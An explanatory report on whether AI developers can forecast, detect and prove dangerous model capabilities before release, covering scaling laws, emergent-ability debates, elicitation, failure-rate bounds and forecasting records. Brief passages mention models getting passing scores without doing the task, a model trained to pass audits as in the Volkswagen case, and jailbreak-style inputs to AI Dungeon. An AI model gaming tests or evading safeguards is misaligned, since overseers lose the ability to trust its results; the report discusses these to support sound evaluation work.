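# Can AI developers know a model's dangerous capabilities before release, and can anyone else check?

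## How a model gets from training to release, and who can see it

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have them for weeks or months before the public can use them. During that time, a model may already have a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, helping someone make a biological weapon, or automating AI research. Developers seldom need to aim for such abilities. They train one large model on a very broad body of text and code, and the skill it uses to find and fix bugs can also be used to attack software.

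This report asks whether a developer can find out, before release, what dangerous things its model can do, and whether anyone outside the company can check what the developer reports. These are separate questions, because a company could know its model thoroughly and have no way to prove it to people who have never used the model. It could also publish everything it found and have missed something important.

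### How researchers first stated the problem

The worry took roughly its present form in 2022 and 2023. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that a model's loss, which measures its error at the task it trains on, falls smoothly as the developer adds computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Developers can therefore forecast the loss, but particular abilities can improve much less smoothly. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while a version with 13 billion got 8% and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Both patterns can hold because any single task is a tiny part of what the model does. The paper compared this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than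 a given day.

They also wrote that even after training, a model's makers and users may be unaware of most of its capabilities. A language model accepts any text, so an ability can go unnoticed until somebody happens to type the input that brings it out. One of their examples was AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, whose players found inputs that got the game to discuss any topic they liked.

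Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed that developers respond by deliberately testing for dangerous abilities throughout a model's life. They distinguished capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which measure what it tends to do with its abilities. Later that year Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, named this difficulty the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" and stressed that it continues after release. Users had discovered, for example, that asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at many problems. They also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a developer must put a model in front of a million people before discovering some of what it can do. If Amodei was right, no amount of testing inside a company will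 find everything. Several contributors to the two 2023 papers worked at the leading AI companies, and everyone who wrote the 2022 paper was at Anthropic, so the companies themselves helped to raise the problem.

### Training, checkpoints and first internal use

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a small number of partners in April 2026, is a useful example because Anthropic described the model's path from training to release in some detail in its system card. A system card is a document in which a developer reports its tests of a particular model.

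In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous amount of text. The developer can track the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, as it falls. It can also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model from particular moments in training, and test any of them. Shevlane and colleagues recommended starting earlier, with tests on smaller experimental models and forecasts for the large one, and then repeating the tests at regular intervals during training. Anthropic reports that early signs during Mythos Preview's training pointed to very strong general capabilities.

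Outsiders ordinarily see almost none of this while it happens, though Anthropic says website operators can tell when the crawler it uses to gather training data has visited. The public account comes later and is brief. For Mythos Preview, it describes a proprietary mix of public internet data, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, with a few lines on cleaning and filtering. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a system card that Anthropic published in November, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful difference between the card's training summary and earlier ones.

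Next comes post-training, in which the developer turns a text predictor into an assistant with particular manners and values and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Refusals interfere with testing, because a model that refuses a question about viruses may still be able to answer it. Developers therefore keep a helpful-only version, which hasn't had the training that produces refusals, and use it to measure what the model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 takes several biology scores from an earlier helpful-only checkpoint for this reason, though even that version occasionally refused. The tested model can therefore differ from the released one both in its safeguards and in the point in training at which it was saved.

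Next the company's staff begin to use the model, which can happen well before outside release. This carries its own risks because staff may let the model write code or operate company systems. Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a highly capable coding assistant might need tests before internal use, in case it could insert subtle vulnerabilities into the code. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before opening an early version to wide internal use. It wanted assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. Once staff are using a model, Anthropic also collects their reports of what it does well and badly as evidence, though it describes them as inherently subjective.

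Outsiders can see almost nothing of this stage. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, cited an OpenAI model that had performed at gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition but that the company would not release for months. Some information comes out at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both have sections on internal deployment, although the one for GPT-6 Astra takes up less than a page of a document more than seventy pages long.

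### What the safety tests look like

A common cybersecurity test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must find a "flag", usually a short string of text, that evaluators have hidden in a target computer system. The UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that evaluators give the model a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, a prompting procedure and help in recovering from errors. Scoring is automatic because the model either captures the flag or fails to.

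One of the biology tests Anthropic uses is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice virology questions that include images, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic treats a model's score as notable if it reaches the human expert average of 0.221. Question sets like this are easy to rerun on many checkpoints, but they are weak evidence of whether a person could finish a long and failure-prone project with the model's help. Anthropic therefore also has specialists work through weapons scenarios with the model and rate its assistance from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts could supply.

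A model may score low only because the testers did not bring out its best performance. The work of doing so is called elicitation. Testers may rewrite their instructions, adjust settings that control how predictable the output is, train the model further on similar tasks, break through its safeguards, give it tools, or build a better scaffold around it. The AI Security Institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach what a well-motivated actor might. This shortfall is called the elicitation gap, and any low score could partly reflect it. Time also limits how much testers can do. The institute estimates that light automated tests take a few days, while full expert testing and studies with human participants can take several weeks.

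Developers compare a model's test scores with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they have said they will add safeguards or reconsider their plans. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of every level of severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon with catastrophic potential.

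Somebody has to judge how test scores relate to the real-world events these definitions describe. The AI Security Institute says it aims to decide in advance which results would count as crossing each threshold, but practice falls short of this aim. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that its November model had not reached the company's higher biology threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have changed the decision.

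Developers set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities they test for and how they respond to them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that itself tests models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the twelve used capability thresholds, nine set out when or how often to test, and seven addressed elicitation. The threats covered most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

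### Outside testers, partners and the public

Before release, some developers let outside groups they choose test the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For its September 2026 models, Anthropic ran most tests itself and gave external evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

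Outside testers can get far more access to a model than the public does. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that SecureBio had access to OpenAI's model for about three weeks before release, sent preliminary findings after four days, and received updated versions along the way. One version, which OpenAI never released, had no biological safeguards. All the versions shared the same underlying checkpoint, so SecureBio could compare safeguards closely but could not use the versions to track how the model's abilities had grown during training.

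Customers may get access next. Anthropic let some of them run their own tests on Claude Fable 5 before its launch, and published feedback from them in the announcement. Release means making a model available to outside users of any kind, and it often happens in steps. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers over the following days. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to partners working on cyber defence, but still published a long system card that the public could read.

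Wide release lets anyone experiment with a model, and many thousands of people trying unusual ideas are good at finding what a small team missed, but they are still testing the product with its safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply and are approved. A user who fails to get dangerous help from Fable therefore learns something about the safeguards but little about the underlying model.

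### Three senses of "know"

"Knowing" a model's dangerous capabilities can mean *predicting* an ability before any model has it, *detecting* the ability once it exists, or *demonstrating* the finding to someone else. A company makes a prediction when it expects, based on how its smaller models performed, that its next one will be able to break into well-defended computer systems. It detects the ability when a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, starts breaking into hard targets in tests. It has demonstrated the finding only when someone with no reason to trust the company can confirm it.

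A developer can predict, detect or disclose a capability without doing the other two. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed how much step-by-step prompting improved its performance. The model already had the ability, but its developer had evidently not detected all of it. A company may also detect a capability it failed to predict, or detect one and tell nobody.

Secrecy mainly affects demonstration. A developer that shuts outsiders out still has the training data, the checkpoints and the helpful-only version. Shevlane and colleagues held that nothing can substitute for a developer's own tests, because its researchers understand the model's design and have deeper access than outsiders get. The main limit on prediction and detection is the state of the science. Secrecy still hampers both somewhat, because fewer people are experimenting and companies learn less from one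 another's surprises. This is partly why Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to report worrying results to each other.

An outsider with only the system card cannot rerun the tests on the helpful-only version, look at earlier checkpoints, or find out whether the company ran other tests that it did not report. A good score alone also does not prove that a model is safe. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a developer could train a model to pass an external audit, and compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars performed well under test conditions and badly on the road. They suggested that auditors keep some of their tests private.

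They also gave reasons against publishing everything. Detailed results could encourage new weapons programmes, test questions could be used to train a dangerous model, and attackers could use the same elicitation methods as testers. Rivals who see how capable an upcoming model is might rush their own. They suggested one compromise, in which a developer would tell other developers that a model had passed a high threshold but withhold the details until deployment. Anyone who receives only that notice has to take the developer's word for it, unless an independent tester has repeated the tests.

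## Forecasting abilities before and during training

A developer that could predict a dangerous capability before training a model would have months to build safeguards or change its plans. Developers can already predict a model's loss quite precisely. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how much this helps developers predict what the model will be able to do.

### From computing power to loss to task scores

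Developers calculate a model's loss on each token, then average it over a large amount of text. If the model gives a probability of 25% to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. A model that was certain of the right token would have a loss of zero.

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of several small models and then extend to a larger one. A common form is

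L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and b is a negative number. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because nothing can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss shrinks by a fixed proportion each time compute grows tenfold. If b were −0.05, for example, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the reducible loss, and a thousand times would remove about 29%.

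A developer cannot tell from a model's loss alone whether it can break into a computer, so forecasters add a second step. They test the small models on a task, work out how the score depends on the loss, and use that relationship to predict the large model's score from its expected loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, explain that many researchers find this more stable than predicting scores directly from compute, because models of different sizes that reach the same loss tend to do about equally well on a task. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with nearly identical losses performed quite differently.

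### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt to forecast both the loss and a task score of a leading model. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss from models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Before training finished, OpenAI also registered a prediction of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, based on models that had used at most a thousandth of the compute.

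The coding forecast only worked for problems that the small models could sometimes solve, because very low success rates are hard to measure. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close for most of them, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

OpenAI also described a task, "hindsight neglect", on which earlier models got worse as they grew. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have given the wrong forecast. In the task, a model sees several bets in which the good bets won and the bad ones lost, and must then say whether someone was right to take a bet whose result did not match its odds. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the examples are correctly labelled but misleading, because a model could get them all right by looking only at whether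 each bet won.

The missing 15 problems are the more serious limitation for safety, because the dangerous abilities developers most want to predict are often ones that small models never show. Readers of the report could see that the points lay close to the line, but they could not repeat the forecast, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute and its charts showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

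### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) accepted that loss follows predictable curves across a very wide range of scales, but argued that many abilities do not. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. As models get larger, performance on such an ability stays near chance and then climbs steeply.

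Different abilities appeared at very different scales. GPT-3's improvement in three-digit addition began at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, took roughly a hundred times as much. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason, but Google's PaLM later beat chance by using more compute, without the design changes they had proposed.

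Wei and colleagues also raised an objection to their own argument. Many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer, so gradual improvement can look sudden. On six of the emergent tasks, they found that loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise. Some of the jumps also came on classification tasks, where the lack of partial credit for long answers could not explain them.

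Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, took the objection much further. They found that more than 92% of the abilities earlier researchers had marked as emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One rule gives a point only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model gives its highest probability to the right option. When they tested the GPT-3 family on arithmetic and counted wrong characters instead of marking each answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they asked many more questions, even the smallest models beat chance under the exact-match rule.

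Other researchers still found jumps after changing the scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested checkpoints with smoother measures, including the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer. Performance began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same time, although results from small models may not carry over to the largest ones.

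The way multiple-choice tests are scored also makes performance harder to predict from compute. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this problem using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On one set of school science questions, the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the right answer tracked compute closely for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when the researchers measured the probability relative to the other options, and it fell further when they only marked answers right or wrong.

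This happens because the score also depends on the wrong answers. Suppose extra compute raises a model's probability for the right option from 10% to 20%, and for a wrong option from 5% to 30%. The model now gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right option a higher probability than before. The Brier score, which the 2023 paper used to make jumps disappear, did not solve this problem.

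### How a smooth trend can give a late warning

Even if every sudden jump resulted from how abilities were scored, developers could still get very little warning. The 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues gives a formula that helps explain why. If a task needs L correct steps in a row, and the model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing the task is about p^L. For example, if breaking into a company's network took 50 steps and one mistake ruined the attempt, the model's chance of success would be about p^50.

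| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps | Chance that 20 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | more than 99.9% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 90% |
| 95% | 8% | 20% |
| 99% | 61% | almost zero |

A tester who makes 20 attempts with each model will probably see no successes at either 80% or 90% accuracy, although the second model makes half as many mistakes. An increase of only four percentage points, from 95% to 99%, turns an occasional success into a likely one. A developer that looked only at completed break-ins would see none for a long time and then a rapid rise.

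A developer that measured each step could make a better forecast. The logarithm of the chance of success is 50 times the logarithm of the accuracy per step, so if one follows a smooth curve, the other does too. OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of GPT-4's success rate on coding problems, rather than the success rate itself, for much the same reason.

This approach only works if the developer knows what the steps are and can test them. Steps in real tasks also vary in difficulty, and a model that notices its mistakes can fix them, so the true curve could rise earlier than the table suggests. The harm to a victim also comes from the completed attack, which either happens or does not. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that in many settings that matter for policy, the result people care about may itself be all-or-nothing.

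### Methods that try to give earlier warning

Snell and colleagues looked for a way to predict an ability that current models do not yet have. They took checkpoints of a language model with 3 billion parameters, nearly all of which performed at chance on four standard tests, and gave them extra training on examples from each test. This is called fine-tuning. The ability then appeared in weaker checkpoints than it otherwise would have, and more examples made it appear earlier still. The researchers described the pattern with the formula

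E(D) = k·log(D)^α + C

where E is the loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants that they fitted to the data. They then extended the curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the loss at which a model should acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

The forecasts were accurate on all four tests when the researchers checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The amount of warning varied by test. The researchers could predict the ability from models trained with 4.3 times less compute for general knowledge and 3.9 times less for school mathematics, but only 2.3 times less for grammar and 1.9 times less for common sense. The paper describes these gaps as far short of the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's coding forecast.

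For a model of fixed size, compute grows in proportion to the text it has processed. A fourfold lead therefore gives a warning about a quarter of the way through training, and a twofold lead gives one about halfway through. That could still help a developer willing to pause. To forecast a dangerous ability this way, however, the developer would need examples to train on, often a few hundred, and would have to create a more dangerous model.

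Another approach is to look for early signs inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when induction heads will form during training. These are small mechanisms that recognise a repeated pattern in a text and continue it. The researchers forecast the timing for individual training runs and passed a blind test whose criteria they had set in advance. They also measured the method's false alarm rate, using runs in which they had prevented the ability from forming. Researchers already understand induction heads well enough to know what to look for, but nobody has a comparable description of what makes a model good at planning a cyberattack.

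Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analyzed benchmark scores from 77 existing models in 21 families instead of training new models. They found that three underlying quantities explained about 97% of the variation in scores. One of these, which they interpreted as general capability, explained nearly 80%, and within each family it rose steadily with the logarithm of compute.

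They then used 47 weaker models to estimate how these quantities related to performance on other tasks, and checked the relationships on 30 stronger models. The method predicted performance on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. In a separate test, it predicted from weaker models how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, with good results.

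These forecasts are impressive, but they are easier than predicting the performance of a model that does not exist yet. The method needs the new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, or a good estimate of them, so it mainly predicts scores on hard tests from scores on easier ones. The predictions for emergent tasks also relied on results from weaker models that already did slightly better than chance.

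Lourie and colleagues examined how often task forecasts work, using 46 tasks from an earlier study whose results had supported such forecasts. They found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to follow, or showed no trend. Small experimental choices could change the trend. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, although both used many of the same materials. The result comes from only two sets of experiments, and Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may overcome the difficulty.

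Forecasts have since improved somewhat. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that learns from the losses on individual tokens, because an average hides the differences between them. The network predicted accuracy across 66 tasks 44% better than a standard S-shaped curve.

### Forecasting rare behaviour after release

Developers also need to forecast what a finished model will do when millions of people use it. A test with a thousand prompts can easily miss a response that occurs once in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this risk by measuring how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if the model refuses on a single try. One prompt might have a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and another a 1% chance.

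The method takes the ten most dangerous prompts in the test, converts each prompt's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare such prompts are. Extending the line gives an estimate for the worst prompt in a much larger set. The researchers tested this on automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across a wider range of tests, some with only 100 prompts, the estimate was that close 72% of the time, and it was too low in 34% of cases.

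All of this assumes that real users send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. The experiments also left out attackers who learn from each failure and adjust their next attempt, as a determined attacker would.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested forecasts of rare behaviour on eleven models, using 44 prompts at a time from a collection of toxic messages that people had sent to chatbots. For every model, the forecast was too low at some scale of use, by a factor of 5 to 246 at the model's worst scale. Larger models were not consistently easier to predict. The samples were very small and the test covered only one kind of behaviour, so these factors are a poor guide to how large the errors would be elsewhere. But because the forecasts can be too low, a developer should not treat one as an upper limit on risk.

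### When abilities come from reinforcement learning

Most scaling forecasts start from pretraining loss. This made sense for GPT-4, because OpenAI found that the pretrained model and the version trained further with human feedback did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as math or programming problems and training strengthens whatever led to success.

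Reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% before OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to 24% after it. OpenAI trained o3 with a large amount of reinforcement learning, but the model also spent longer reasoning about each problem, and the scores do not separate the two effects.

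The 50-step example suggests why such gains could arrive quickly. A model with 90% accuracy per step completes the task about once in 200 attempts. A tester who makes 20 attempts will probably conclude that the model cannot do the task. But a developer that runs 100,000 attempts will collect roughly 500 successes and can train the model on them. The same reasoning suggests that experiments with smaller models may mislead, since a model that never succeeds produces no successful attempts to train on.

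Developers can still plot a model's success against the compute used for reinforcement learning and extend the curve. But the curve covers only the tasks they chose to train on, and the danger may lie in a task they never tried. Snell and colleagues warn that their method may not work for models trained in substantially different ways, or for agents that must combine many skills.

Past data can also make forecasts look better than they are. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training a model on material related to a test can make its scores look more predictable, but the scores can then partly reflect when the model was made. A newer model may score higher partly because its developer prepared it more thoroughly for the test.

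### How public forecasts have fared

People outside the companies have to base their forecasts on published scores, past trends and their own judgement. They usually forecast what AI will be able to do by a certain date.

Forecasters predicted 2025 benchmark results reasonably well. Epoch AI compared forecasts for the end of that year with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly the 40.7% that models reached. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and models reached 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

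Forecasts for 2026 have done much worse. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In August 2025, Todd had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. Models reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

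Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people about three hours. AI passed that mark in April. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

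Todd found that the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The leaders may have benefited from seeing unreleased models, or they may just have been habitual optimists during a period of fast progress. Eighteen months is too short to tell which.

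Todd gives two reasons for the errors in the early forecasts. Todd had assumed that AI progress, which sped up in 2024, would partly return to its earlier pace, and had given too little weight to improvements in low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is easy to dismiss, but on a steady exponential trend it represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Most of the misses came from the same unexpectedly fast trend, so they shouldn't each count as an independent failure. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by this point.

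A company forecasting its own next model knows how much compute it will use and roughly how it will train the model, which makes the task easier in one respect than it is for outsiders. The public record shows how badly outsiders can misjudge the pace of progress, so it does not measure how well a developer can forecast.

### Whether dangerous abilities are harder to forecast

General ability seems easier to forecast than a specific dangerous ability, mainly because averages smooth out the surprises in individual tasks. Ruan and colleagues explained most of the differences between models with a single measure of general capability, while Lourie and colleagues found predictable trends in fewer than half of individual tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, likewise reports that researchers can predict the average loss before training, but that sudden transitions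 can still make the same approach fail for individual capabilities.

Public forecasts offer only weak evidence that dangerous abilities are especially hard to predict. The forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was the least accurate in Epoch AI's comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2025 that AI had crossed an important biosecurity threshold early that year, although most of the experts it surveyed had not expected this until 2030. But forecasters made equally striking errors about mathematics and programming, so these cases could reflect fast AI progress in general.

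The stronger reason is that developers have less data to forecast from. Few test tasks closely resemble a real attack, and small models may fail all of them, which leaves no trend to extend to larger models. Even if developers could forecast a test score accurately, they would still not know whether the model could cause the real-world harm that a capability threshold describes.

General forecasts are still useful as a warning to test more thoroughly. Ruan and colleagues found that programming ability was especially important in predicting how well models act as agents, and attacks on software require many of the same skills. A developer that expects a large improvement in programming therefore has good reason to prepare harder cybersecurity tests before its existing ones become too easy. Signs of strong general ability during training, such as those Anthropic saw in Claude Mythos Preview,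 can also serve as a warning.

Outsiders could learn more about how well developers forecast capabilities if developers published their predictions before they knew the results. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. If developers did this for their tests of dangerous capabilities, outsiders could count how often a new model's results differed from its developer's predictions.

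## What a test result can and cannot establish

Because forecasts can miss dangerous abilities, developers also have to test the model itself. If a model breaks into a test computer even once, its developer knows it can. A model that fails might still succeed in a different test, or with other tools or instructions.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) treats test results as lower bounds, because a model can do at least what it has already done and may be able to do much more. Even a success needs checking, because models sometimes get a passing score without doing the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation searches for such cases automatically, then has several people review the suspicious ones.

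### How much a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times and fails every time. If the attempts are independent and its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^100, which equals 5% when p is about 3%. If the true rate were any higher, 100 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call this value a 95% upper bound on the success rate. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of the bound unless there are very few attempts.

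Tests will often miss an ability that works 1% of the time. The chance that it never appears in 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or 37%. But someone who makes 500 attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of missing an ability that works 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 94% |
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
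| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% |

A 1% success rate matters more if the attacker can recognise a success. It's usually clear whether an attack on software has worked, so an attacker can run the model hundreds of times and keep one that works. Someone following laboratory instructions may not find out for weeks that a step was wrong, and can't easily try 500 versions.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. METR runs each of its tasks six times. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it found that an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task that the model always fails gives almost no information about the next task. If a developer tries ten tasks ten times each, and the model either always succeeds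 or always fails at each task, the 100 attempts give only ten independent results. If all ten are failures, the upper bound on the share of similar tasks that the model can do is 26%.

A developer can reduce this uncertainty by running more attempts and adding more tasks. An outsider can calculate the bound only if the developer publishes how many of each it used.

### Better tools and prompts

More attempts with a poor setup only measure more precisely how the model does with that setup. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write data past the end of its allotted memory. When Project Naptime put GPT-4 Turbo in a better scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the flaws with a single attempt and all of them with several.

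Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains on a common scale by estimating how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C does as well with a new technique as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. Most of the techniques they studied had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20.

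| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Training the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, math and questions about time | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
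| Running the model as an agent that can learn from its mistakes | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a math benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

These are rough estimates. Davidson and colleagues took the numbers from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single figure. They also did not know how far the gains would add up if someone combined several techniques. And a gain on math equal to training with 20 times the compute doesn't mean the model improves that much at everything.

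The costs matter as much for safety as the gains, because many organisations that could not afford to train a leading model can afford to improve one. A developer's test shows what the model could do with the techniques the testers knew about, but users may have the model for months or years afterwards. Many of the techniques from 2023 are now standard, so a careful tester already uses them. The remaining worry is techniques that people invent after the test.

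Newer evidence suggests that the choice between two good scaffolds can matter much less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compared five models on the same tasks under METR's old and new testing software. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under the old software. METR measures a model's ability by the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Under the new software, this length fell from 94 to 78 minutes for o3 and rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the margins of error were wide. On a larger set of tasks, three of the models scored almost the same under the old and new software.

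METR's comparison does not measure the whole elicitation gap, because it covered two general-purpose setups and neither was the best that specialists could build for a particular kind of attack. Barnett and Thiergart thought elicitation might become easier as developers trained models to act as agents, because such models would depend less on specialized scaffolds, but they called this very uncertain.

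### Tasks that differ from the real threat

Testers can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they use stand-ins for dangerous acts. If a model correctly answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity test, it will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set. It could do better or worse against a real company's network.

Tests can easily overstate a model's capabilities. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks taken from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

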